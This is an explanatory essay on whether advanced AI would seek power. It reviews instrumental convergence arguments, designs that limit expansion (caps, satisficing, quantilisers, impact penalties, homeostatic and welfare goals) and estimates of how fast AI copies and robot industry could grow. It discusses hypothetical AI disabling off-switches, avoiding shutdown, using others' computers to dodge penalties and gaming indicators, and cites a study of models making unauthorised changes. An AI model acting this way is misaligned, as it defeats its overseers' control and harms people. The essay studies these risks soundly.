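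Gallow denies that these biases amount to a drive for resources or even for survival. Suppose Sia can choose a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Playing opens up more later choices, so the bias favours playing. Eliminating humanity might also leave Sia with fewer decisions to make, because other agents tend to force decisions on her. And a bias may be tiny in absolute terms. If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

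*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper by three philosophers, disputes even the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis that they would. He draws an agent's goals at random, assuming only that the draw favors no outcome, that any pattern of values is possible, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can give outcomes a wider range of probabilities. If one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If that position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, as more money, energy or computing power might, the agent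 is practically certain to choose it.

Real choices usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank the options in every such choice and still predict what random agents will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an AI can either rule out one, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each, or raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. Which option gives the AI more power depends on what it wants. An AI that dislikes only one outcome should rule it out, because it is then certain to be satisfied, whereas raising the probability of an outcome it likes would give it a 5/6 chance. An AI that wants only one outcome should raise that outcome's probability, because that gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3.

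The trade-offs matter less to an AI that could gain almost complete control. Such an AI could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, which would tempt agents with almost any goal unless they were already doing very well or the attempt had severe drawbacks. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what an AI will do in a world of many comparable powers. This explains some of the disagreement over the thesis. Bostrom had in mind a superintelligence with a decisive lead, while Gallow and Thorstad are right that agents like us, who face rivals and real drawbacks, mostly don't try to take over the world.

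### Which goals drive expansion

Whether expansion would serve a goal depends mostly on four properties of that goal. Examining them is more useful than counting possible goals.

The first is that the goal is open-ended. An AI computing pi can always compute another digit, whereas the milk robot is finished when it delivers the milk. Minsky's machine could stop once it had proved the Riemann hypothesis, though more computers might help it until then. A limit on what the AI can gain also limits the risks worth taking. If an AI already has a 99% chance of complete success, extra resources can add at most one percentage point, so it should not accept a 2% risk of failure to get them. It might still take them if doing so carried no risk.

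The second is a long time horizon. Suppose an AI can make one tonne of paperclips a year, or spend ten years building a larger factory that then makes ten tonnes a year. With an 11-year deadline, it should not expand, because expanding would yield 10 tonnes instead of 11. Over a century, expanding would yield 900 tonnes instead of 100.

Third, the AI must not discount the future too heavily. With no deadline, the larger factory is worth building only if the AI values a paperclip made next year at more than about 79% of one made this year. An agent that cares only about its next reward has no reason to seek options for later. But impatience and short deadlines deter an AI from expanding only while expansion is slow. If the larger factory took a month to build, even an AI that valued next year's paperclips at half of this year's would build it.

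Finally, the goal must be about the state of the world. An AI that wants the world to contain as many honest answers as possible would gain from a second power station, while one that wants only to answer the present question honestly would not, even though the two may behave identically in a chat window. An AI could also have a strong aversion to seizing power, which Tarsney accepts could outweigh any instrumental reason to do so. If we knew nothing about the AI, we would have to consider a liking for power equally likely. Developers are not in that position, because they can train an AI not to seize power, though they may not be able to tell whether the training worked.

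A goal with all four properties might be only one of an AI's concerns. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence arguments assume a single optimiser with one overriding goal, while evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly note that a state can seek power without destroying its competitors, perhaps because it places at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. Other motives can restrain an agent, but only if they are strong enough. Many people care about wildlife, yet humans have turned a large part of the world's forests into farmland.

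## Whether limits and wider welfare can be written into the goal

An obvious response to these arguments is to give the AI a goal that has a stopping point or includes people and nature. To compare these proposals, suppose an AI runs a paperclip factory beside a river, has an order for one million paperclips, and has been told nothing about the river.

### Capped goals

The simplest limit is to score the AI 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 if they don't, so that extra paperclips add nothing to its score. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the AI might still not stop at a million. A reasonable AI is never completely certain that it has succeeded, since it may have miscounted or some of the paperclips may be faulty. Counting them again therefore always raises its expected score slightly, and if its goal includes nothing else, it has no reason to stop counting.

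Suppose the AI is 99.99% sure it has filled the order, and each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first recount adds 0.00009 to its expected score and the next adds 0.000009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. After a few recounts, the AI might gain more by building more accurate sensors, guarding the warehouse, or making sure nobody switches it off before it finishes checking.

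This argument assumes that checking doesn't lower the AI's score. Suppose the score also falls by a millionth for every machine-hour the AI uses, and a recount takes ten machine-hours. Each recount then lowers the score by 0.00001. The AI does the first recount because the expected gain is larger than that, and stops there because the gain from a second would be smaller. So even a tiny penalty can end the counting, but it covers only the machine-hours that the AI's designers measure. If the AI can get somebody else's computers to do the checking, those machine-hours don't lower its score.

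### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that real organisms can't find the best of all available options and instead "satisfice", or look for one that is good enough. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) expresses this as a formula in which the agent sets a target, or aspiration level, kᵢ for each thing it cares about and accepts any option whose values vᵢ satisfy vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i. Reaching the target changes how a satisficer behaves, as *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) points out, but not how a maximiser does. The same paper found that a satisficer keeps exploring if its target is too high, so the target has to be reachable.

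The blog post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an AI that aims for an expected total of nine paperclips. It stops making and counting paperclips once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. This deals with Bostrom's objection. The factory AI could likewise stop once it was 90% sure it had filled its order.

However, satisficing doesn't determine which acceptable plan the AI will choose. It could run the existing machines for a month or seize every steelworks in the country. It could also write a second program that makes as many paperclips as possible and keeps going after the first AI has met its goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) calls the possibility of a second program an obvious objection.

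Given an easy order, an AI that took the first adequate plan it thought of would probably just run the machines. But if the customer wanted the million paperclips by tomorrow morning, only drastic plans would be adequate.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design called a quantiliser that avoids some of these problems. It starts from a base distribution of actions, for example how likely a human manager would be to take each one. It then ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top few per cent. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states its main property as

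Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Here D(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution, q is the top fraction from which the quantiliser picks, and Q(a) is the probability that it picks a.

Suppose one manager in 100,000 would fill the order by a method that poisons the river. If that method scores best, a maximiser will use it every time. A quantiliser that picks from the top 10% will use it at most once in 10,000 times, and one that picks from the top 1% at most once in 1,000. Taylor proved that the same factor limits the expected harm that the score leaves out, so with the top 10% this harm is at most ten times what it would be with the human managers. A quantiliser is also unlikely to build a maximiser if human managers hardly ever do.

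The safety of quantilising depends heavily on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trustworthy heap would come from. The plans human managers would choose are not a very good base distribution for protecting rivers. If one in ten managers would dump waste in the water because it is cheaper, the top 10% of plans might consist entirely of dumping.

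The guarantee also weakens when the AI makes many decisions. If it makes 10,000 choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of poisoning the river, the chance that it does so at least once is about 63%. The human managers would have had a chance of about 10%. The guarantee gives no protection against a scheme with 20 separate steps, because if the AI picks each step from its top 10%, the scheme could be up to 10²⁰ times as likely as it was under the managers.

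Carey tested quantilisers on three simple games. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to stay upright and hop forward, but it was scored on how far it leaned forward. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. A quantiliser trained on the top 1% of human attempts, ranked by lean, did substantially better than an agent that imitated all of them. In the other two games, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, though they beat the maximisers in all three. Carey also proved that quantilising gives the best guarantee only when the score tends to overstate how well the AI has done.

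Developers of language models already use a related method: during training, they penalise the model for straying too far from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that this penalty doesn't protect against errors in the reward that are "heavy-tailed", meaning that very large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A model whose average behaviour changes only slightly can still receive an enormous, undeserved reward.

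Designs like these also make an AI less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that weakening optimisation sacrifices too much usefulness for the safety it provides, because it restricts helpful planning as well as harmful planning. The paper describes training that ignores consequences beyond a short horizon and relies on people's approval of each step as more promising.

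### Penalties on side effects

A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 12* suggested ordering the AI to stop after ten paperclips and to let everyone and everything else carry on as before. The reader argued that an AI unable to follow the second half of this order could not follow the first half either. Modern language models would understand both halves. But any factory disturbs the world a little, so the designers still have to decide how much disturbance is acceptable and what baseline to measure it against.

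Current models already show a mild version of the problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 leading models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models did something unauthorised, such as contacting the wrong person, in 15.2% of runs, and in 38.8% when the instructions were ambiguous. Even among runs where the model completed the task, 12.8% included an unauthorised change.

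Researchers have tried to write a general penalty for side effects, so that nobody has to list them in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the AI a total reward of

r − β × d

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets how much that matters. With a suitable β, an AI will break eggs to make an omelette, because it can't earn the reward otherwise, but it will walk around a vase instead of through it.

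The choice of baseline is surprisingly important, because some natural choices give the AI bad incentives:

| Baseline | What the factory AI might do |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | Stop the town from building a bridge, because that would also change the world |
| The world as it would be if the AI had never acted | Make the paperclips, collect the reward, then melt them down |
| The world as it would be if the AI did nothing at this step | Neither of these, but it may overlook delayed damage unless it predicts what each action leads to |

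Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and predicting the later effects of both.

The designers must also choose how to measure d. If d only records whether the AI can still get back to the baseline, every irreversible change earns the maximum penalty. Once the AI has broken one vase, it can break a hundred more for nothing. Relative reachability avoids this with

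d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

where R(x, s) is how easily the AI can get from x to s. Killing every fish in the river puts more states out of reach than killing a few, so it costs more.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise this idea and call the result attainable utility preservation. The designers supply some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the AI loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them:

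adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = sum over auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the AI could do at goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. SCALE(s) is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over all these goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not deter an AI from avoiding shutdown, because avoiding shutdown leaves it able to do more than it could if switched off. Counting gains also makes instrumental convergence a safeguard. A second power station would help with nearly any goal, so acquiring one would change the AI's ability to pursue nearly all the auxiliary goals and would bring a large penalty.

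Turner and colleagues tried the method in five small grid worlds. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner from which nothing could retrieve it, bumped into a person, and disabled its off-switch. The full version of the method avoided all of these and passed every test. A simpler version prevented side effects in the crate test with as few as five random goals.

But the strength of the penalty, λ, is hard to set. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task, and when λ was too small, the side effects returned. Designers could start with a high λ and lower it until the AI did something useful, but that relies on the AI behaving the same way after the tests as during them.

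The method also requires that doing nothing be safe. If the AI already controlled a dam upstream, doing nothing might flood the town, and the formula would penalise it for preventing the flood. Random goals also don't give a fishery more weight than a heap of gravel. Turner and colleagues suggest adding goals that are relevant to the task. These could include the health of the river, but someone would have to think of adding it.

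*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) combines a penalty of this kind with a capped task reward in a strict order of priority. Deferring to people, keeping the off-switch available, telling the truth and having a low impact all come before the task, so no amount of task reward can outweigh them. The paper proves limits on how often such an agent would violate these priorities, but the proof assumes the agent has learned each one accurately and plans nearly optimally.

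### Homeostatic goals

A goal can penalize too much as well as too little, just as a living body is harmed by being either too hot or too cold. For example, the factory AI could receive a score of −(n − 1,000,000)², where n is the number of paperclips. Unlike a cap, this would give the AI a reason to stop production at a million, because 1.1 million paperclips would score as badly as 900,000.

But it might still count forever. When the AI is unsure of n, its expected loss is

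(average n − 1,000,000)² + variance of n

and it can always try to reduce the variance, which measures its uncertainty.

*aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* describes a goal without this drawback. The AI only has to make the expected value of a quantity equal to a target, so uncertainty about the count no longer matters. But if the target were one million paperclips, an AI could meet it by tossing a coin and making either two million or none, so the designers would have to rule out such gambles separately.

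Homeostatic goals are more attractive when there are several of them, because an AI that must keep both the number of paperclips and the amount of river water within a range can't sacrifice one for the other. The BioBlue experiments test whether language models can keep such balances. Homeostatic goals can still lead to interference. For example, an AI that had to keep the river at a fixed level might take control of every farm that drew water from it.

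### Whose welfare?

All these limits restrict what an AI takes or changes, but few specify what is worth protecting. Designers could instead include welfare in the goal, if they could agree on whose to include.

An AI that served only the wants of people alive today could easily ruin ecosystems. It would fill orders for paperclips, meat and air travel for as long as people placed them, without considering future generations, who can't place orders. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) adds that what people buy is a poor guide to what they need, because it depends on their income and on advertising.

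An AI that served only ecosystems could be just as dangerous to people. If the town's sewage is the river's main problem, the most reliable remedy is to remove the town. The same reasoning applies to the planet, since human activity is now the main pressure on most ecosystems.

People give several reasons for including other living things in the goal. One is self-interest, since people depend on ecosystems for food, water and a stable climate, and don't fully understand which species they can do without. Another is that many animals can suffer. Jeremy Bentham thought this mattered rather than their ability to reason, and Peter Singer has argued that it is prejudice to count equal suffering for less because of the sufferer's species. A third, associated with the ecologist Aldo Leopold, is that species and whole ecosystems are valuable in themselves.

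These arguments support different goals. Suppose the river contains pike, which eat smaller fish. An AI whose goal was to reduce suffering might remove the pike, while one whose goal was to preserve the ecosystem would protect them. One that served only human interests would keep whichever fish people found useful. A conservationist can leave such questions open, but a superintelligence with a fixed goal would act on one answer, perhaps over the whole planet.

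Designers might avoid some of this by protecting people's ability to choose for themselves. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an AI that tends to increase people's power to pursue a wide variety of possible goals, without maximising it. They cautiously suggest that this may be safer than having the AI maximise welfare directly. Such an AI would have some reason to preserve the fish, because people might want to catch or watch them, but it would have no other reason to protect animals.

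### Post-growth economics

O'Neill and colleagues argue that an AI developed in an economy that aims for endless growth is likely to pursue growth too, possibly at humanity's expense. They draw on post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should aim for well-being within ecological limits instead of rising GDP.

O'Neill and colleagues' alternative for AI is a form of satisficing. The AI's goal would be to meet several thresholds at once, and doing very well on one would not make up for failing another. They take the thresholds from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut". Its inner ring is a minimum for human needs such as health, education and energy. Its outer ring is a set of planetary boundaries, which are limits on pressures such as climate change, water use and the conversion of wild land. In Simon's notation, these boundaries add upper limits to the minimums. O'Neill and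 colleagues find it harder to imagine a paperclip catastrophe from an AI tasked with "getting us into the Doughnut" than from one that maximises GDP.

They are probably right about that comparison. The factory AI would have to leave enough water in the river however many paperclips people wanted, and it would gain nothing by pushing any figure past its threshold. But satisficing still has its usual difficulties. An AI could meet the thresholds by drastic means, and if the human minimum were a percentage of the population, it could reach 100% by removing people in need from the population. The Doughnut is also a list of indicators, and a capable optimiser may sacrifice whatever the list leaves out. Wild animals matter in it mainly as parts of ecosystems, and the "Earth alignment principle" that O'Neill and colleagues hope to put into practice would have AI promote planetary stability "for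 the benefit of humankind".

The claim that a growth economy produces growth-seeking AI is weaker. Developers train models on text, human ratings and the results of tasks, and GDP isn't the training target, so the economy influences the models less directly. Competition for customers may lead companies to reward results more heavily, which could produce the kind of narrow goal that O'Neill and colleagues fear.

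Some of their proposals don't depend on the AI's goal. They recommend caps on data centres' energy use, limits on computing power, taxes on environmental damage, and a preference for AI tools over autonomous agents. An energy cap would restrain an indifferent AI as well as a benevolent one, for as long as people could enforce it.

### Could growth ease the limits?

Many economists and environmentalists disagree with the post-growth view. Richer societies can afford sewage works and clean power stations, and better technology gets more out of each hectare and each tonne of ore. Britain emits about half the greenhouse gases it did in 1990, although its economy is much larger. Some of the fall came from moving factories abroad, but total emissions including those from imported goods have also fallen. High-yield farming can leave more land for forests. A superintelligence might go much further,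 with cheap fusion power, near-complete recycling and asteroid mines, and a strict limit on growth could delay all of this.

O'Neill and colleagues reply that economic activity remains closely tied to energy and materials, and that efficiency often leads people to use more of both. They call this a rebound effect. For example, the owners of a more efficient factory usually expand production instead of just keeping the savings. They add that countries already have the technology to replace fossil fuels, so the main obstacles are social and political.

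Either side could be right about a particular resource, depending on how fast output grows and how fast the amount of the resource needed per unit falls. If the factory halves the water it needs per paperclip every ten years, and output grows by 50% in that time, total water use falls by a quarter and the river recovers. But if output doubles every five years, it quadruples in ten, and total water use doubles despite the better technology.

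The historical record is also weaker evidence about an indifferent AI than about people. Britain cleaned up its rivers and air because its citizens wanted them clean and were willing, as voters and customers, to pay for it. An AI that gave no weight to rivers would have the same water-saving technology, but would use it only when that helped it make more paperclips.

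## How fast machines and copies of an AI could multiply

Machines could multiply much faster than the human population or economic output per person has grown, because software takes minutes to copy and robots could build more robots without depending on human workers. The human population took about 48 years to grow from four billion to eight billion. Output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, which means it doubles every 35 years. An AI that expanded at similar rates might give people decades to respond, even if it had good reason to expand.

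### Copies of an AI

Raising and educating a worker takes around twenty years. Copying a trained AI takes only as long as moving a large file to another computer, and the copy starts with all the skills of the original. The number of copies therefore depends on how many computers are available to run them. Carl Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that manufacturers can build hardware quickly as long as its output pays for it. They think population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime.

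The economist Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that fast, cheap copying would drive wages down. His *If Uploads Come First* (1994) is about "uploads", software copies of human brains, but the reasoning applies to any AI that can do a job. Suppose an AI does work worth $30 an hour on hardware that costs $1 an hour to rent and run. Its owner gains $29 an hour, so the owner and competitors start more copies. The first copies take the best-paid work, and each later copy takes work worth slightly less. Copying stops when another copy would earn only the $1 an hour it costs to run.

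Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job falls to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two workers to compete for the job. If training costs a million dollars and the owner makes a million copies, training adds one dollar to the lifetime cost of each.

Thomas Malthus made the same argument about people in 1798, that their numbers would grow until wages covered only the bare necessities. According to an Econlib article about Hanson's later work, the Malthusian model has been "a colossal failure for centuries" as a description of humans, who had fewer children as they grew richer, but it would apply once minds could be copied like software. An AI's owner doesn't have to wait for a copy to grow up, and has a reason to make one whenever it would be profitable.

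A person can't live on $1 an hour. Wages might not fall at once, because machines also make human workers more productive at the jobs that remain. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, expects wages to rise at first for this reason and to fall later, when computers can do most jobs. He also expects total wealth to rise, so people who owned land or shares could still do well. Bostrom is gloomier in *Superintelligence*, where he thinks biological humans might lead poor and meagre lives in a world of many AIs, according to *Superintelligence 18*, from the same online reading group as the guide mentioned earlier.

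The Malthusian argument predicts when copying will stop, but not how many copies will exist by then. If chips were scarce, hardware rents would rise, perhaps to $25 an hour, and copying would stop early. Someone would have to build the computers and power stations to run billions of copies, so the speed of physical production matters more than the speed of copying files.

### Robots that build robots

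Physical production has always depended on the number of people available to work. A company that builds a second factory must also find workers for it, and cheaper machines do not increase the number of people. Robots that could do all the work of making robots, including mining and construction, would remove this limit.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated how fast this might go in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. They expect it to start later than the rapid improvement of AI software and to go more slowly, because physical tasks are harder to automate and a factory takes longer to build than an AI takes to train. They divide it into three stages:

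1. AI directs human workers, for example through phones with cameras and microphones. Better workers might double output, better-run companies might triple it, and office workers who moved to manual jobs might double it again. Davidson and Hadshar put the total gain at about tenfold.
2. Robots replace human workers altogether. No single robot needs to copy itself, as long as a whole set of factories can make all the machines in those factories.
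3. Very small machines build things on a very small scale, which is faster because small objects take less time to make. This is what they mean by nanotechnology.

For the second stage, they estimate in two ways that the initial doubling time would be about a year. The first estimate starts from American manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. If all of that value were new equipment and buildings, the stock would double in about two years. That is too optimistic because human labour accounts for roughly half the cost of production and robots would cost money too. But robots could work at night, and better management by AI might make production two to four times faster.

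Davidson and Hadshar's other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that worked day and night under expert direction might do six times as much, which would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But today's robot prices are for robots made in existing factories, and building new factories in a few months would be very expensive. They therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about one because AI would replace the engineers and managers. The figure isn't precise, since elsewhere in the same appendix they write "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years.

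Growth could then speed up, because manufacturers usually get better at making things as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar guess from the history of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before robots became twice as easy to make, which would halve the doubling time. They claim that robots might eventually double in days or weeks, a limit they base on biology. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days, while rats, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks.

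The Earth might fill up with robots before they could multiply that fast. Davidson and Hadshar assume that robots could use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and that each needs 100 watts, like a human body. That allows 100 trillion robots, or more than 10,000 for every person alive. Reaching that number from today's roughly 100,000 humanoid robots takes 30 doublings. If the doubling time starts at a year and halves after every three doublings, all 30 take just under six years. If it halves after every five, they take just under ten years. This is a rough extrapolation over a factor of a billion, and Davidson and Hadshar warn that other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and delay the whole expansion.

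### The Von Neumann growth rate

The most detailed estimates come from *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. It covers the whole economy rather than a single factory. Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all the work but technology otherwise stays the same, and estimates how fast the existing factories, machines and infrastructure could produce more of themselves.

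The answer is the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. It is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Imagine an economy with only one product, a machine that can make more machines. A hundred of them make 150 new ones a year. Fifty go back into production as parts and materials, and 20 replace machines that have worn out, which leaves 80 extra machines for every hundred. In symbols,

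g = (1 − a)/k − δ

where a is the share of output used up as materials (1/3), k is the number of machines needed for each unit of yearly output (2/3), and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year (0.2). This gives g = 0.8. The new machines start work immediately and make more machines before the year is out, so the stock grows by a factor of about 2.2 in a year, not 1.8, and doubles in about ten months.

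A real economy has many products, and each needs some of the others. Steel mills need electricity, power stations need machinery, and machinery needs steel. The US government publishes input-output tables that record what each industry buys from every other, and Binder combined 398 industries from these tables with data on how much equipment each one needs and how fast it wears out. The equation becomes

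x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. Ax is the materials the industries use up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment they need to grow at rate g. The Von Neumann rate is the value of g at which some mix of industries satisfies this equation, with every industry growing at the same rate.

Machinery makes up 17% of output in the modelled economy, compared with 1% today, and construction makes up nearly 20%, compared with 5%. Robots and data centres together account for less than 2%, so their price matters less than one might expect. Binder assumes that a mass-produced humanoid robot costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour around the clock, so it pays for itself in six weeks.

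With these costs, and with factories staffed day and night, Binder finds that the American economy could grow at a maximum rate of 0.788 a year, doubling about every ten and a half months. A cruder version of the calculation gives similar results for other industrial countries. Economies now grow much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest only replaces things that wear out. Investing much more would achieve little because there would be nobody to operate the extra machines.

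### Ore, oil, delays and consumption

The figure of 0.788 leaves out several things that would slow growth. Binder tests them mostly one at a time:

| Assumption, with factories running day and night | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Robots cost ten times as much and AI needs ten times the computing | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Oil and gas extraction needs five times the equipment | 0.58 | 14 months |
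| Fully electric economy, nuclear power | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Fully electric economy, solar power with four hours of storage | 0.45 | 18 months |
| New buildings delayed by six months, equipment by about one | 0.66 | 13 months |
| Moderate depletion and these delays together | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Metal supplies would do little to slow growth at first. Rapid growth would force miners to use poorer ores, but iron is so plentiful that even an economy ten times the present size would need at most 1.4 times as much mining equipment per tonne. Copper would be harder to supply. The average ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% now. An economy ten times the present size would be using ore close to 0.1%, below which the copper no longer forms separate grains and extracting it might take hundreds of times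 as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, with thicker but lighter cables. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings.

Oil is a more serious constraint. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the rest. Natural gas would last until the economy was roughly eight to ten times its present size. There is enough coal for much more growth than that, though burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

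Binder therefore expects a switch to solar or nuclear power, which would slow growth but not stop it. That expectation depends on somebody caring about the climate. In the table, an economy that keeps burning fossil fuels grows faster than an electric one even when oil and gas need five times as much equipment. An indifferent AI would have a reason to keep burning fossil fuels until they ran short or better solar technology allowed faster growth, unless the damage threatened its own machines.

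Construction delays slow growth because materials in a half-built factory produce nothing. In the one-product economy, if the 80 extra machines took a year to install, the growth rate g would satisfy g = 0.8 × e⁻ᵍ, which gives about 0.49. Binder assumes much shorter delays, and points out that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Most factories take one to two years. If delays averaged two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the growth rate would be 0.46, which is still a doubling time of a year and a half.

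Consumption has a larger effect. It nearly halves the growth rate in the last row of the table, which uses a standard economic model of how people weigh present consumption against future growth. Binder thinks competition would push people to consume less. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, the other would be producing twice as much after two years.

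None of these obstacles would stop the first few doublings, but no economy could double every year for long. Ten doublings would make today's economy about a thousand times as large, and it might reach limits on land and waste heat before it ran out of metals.

### From today's economy to the fastest one

All these rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine tools, and changing that would take time. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), an article for general readers, estimates that electricity generation would double about four years after full automation and again about two years later. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. A boom in machinery and construction would come before most of the growth, so people would have some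 warning.

The article also argues that the true maximum rate is higher, because present methods suit human workers and their wages. An automated mine doesn't need a canteen or a payroll department, and a driverless truck doesn't need a cab. Companies also buy machines that last for decades, but if the economy doubled every year, cheap machines that wore out quickly would be a better investment.

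American industry has spent decades replacing workers with equipment, so it now needs more equipment for each tonne of steel than it did in 1947. If robot labour were nearly free, going back to the 1947 method could be cheaper. Allowing for changes of this kind, and assuming no new inventions beyond the AI and robots themselves, Binder estimates a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

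New technology could shorten this further. Binder calculates that a solar grid designed to last one year instead of 25 could take only about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. Even when the factories that make the grid are included, the energy supply would allow a doubling time of between ten days and a month. This fits Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of "days or weeks", which they based on animals. However, Binder's range reflects only the limit set by energy, and chips or complicated machinery might take much longer to multiply.

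### Why economists expect much less

Most economists expect much slower growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists that ended in February 2026. They considered a scenario of rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI can run a business like a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, the median economist predicted annual growth of only 3.5% in the American economy by 2050, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%. The economists gave the rapid-progress scenario a 14% chance.

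They reasoned that businesses may be slow to make good use of AI, as factories and offices took decades to make good use of electricity. Chips, power plants and data centres take years to build. Some economists also pointed to wars and ageing populations, and noted that no developed country has ever sustained growth above 10%.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the most developed version of the sceptical case. They treat production as a chain of tasks in which each is essential, so that output depends heavily on the "weak links", the tasks that go worst. In their model, total output is

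Y = (sum over tasks i of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ, which is below 1, measures how easily one task can make up for another. With σ = 1/2, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). Suppose there are ten tasks, each with an output of 1. If AI makes one of them infinitely productive, total output rises by only 11%. If it does the same for nine, output rises tenfold and then stops until the tenth task improves.

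Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American data. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but only once the last weak links are gone, around 2060. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) concludes that AI may advance rapidly and still have a fairly small effect on growth for a couple of decades. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects automation to come sooner, and so predicts growth of at least 30% in 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest Jones and Tonetti scenario it discusses.

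*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing the risks forward. Somebody with an AI that excelled only at software could do great harm by breaking into the financial system, because damaging one link can break a chain.

### Binder's replies

Binder maintains that predictions of slow growth amount to predictions that full automation will not happen. This is unfair to the economists in the survey, who accepted for the sake of argument that robots could do nearly all industrial work and still predicted 3.5% growth. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, since the economists were forecasting GDP, which values output at its price, while Binder counts physical output. When machines make something very cheaply, its price falls, and its share of GDP can shrink even as the quantity grows rapidly. GDP might grow modestly because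 haircuts and childcare still needed people, while the number of power stations doubled every year. The number of power stations is the better guide to the effect on land and rivers.

The same distinction weakens the objection that some tasks resist automation. Binder points out that an economy of self-reproducing machines has no use for babysitters or singers, so the objection matters only for tasks in mining, construction and manufacturing. If one in twenty of those tasks still needed people, workers could move to it from the other nineteen, and production could grow about twentyfold before it ran out of workers. At one doubling a year that would take a little over four years, and Binder expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then. This works only if displaced workers can learn the remaining tasks, which might be difficult if these are the specialised jobs in a chip factory.

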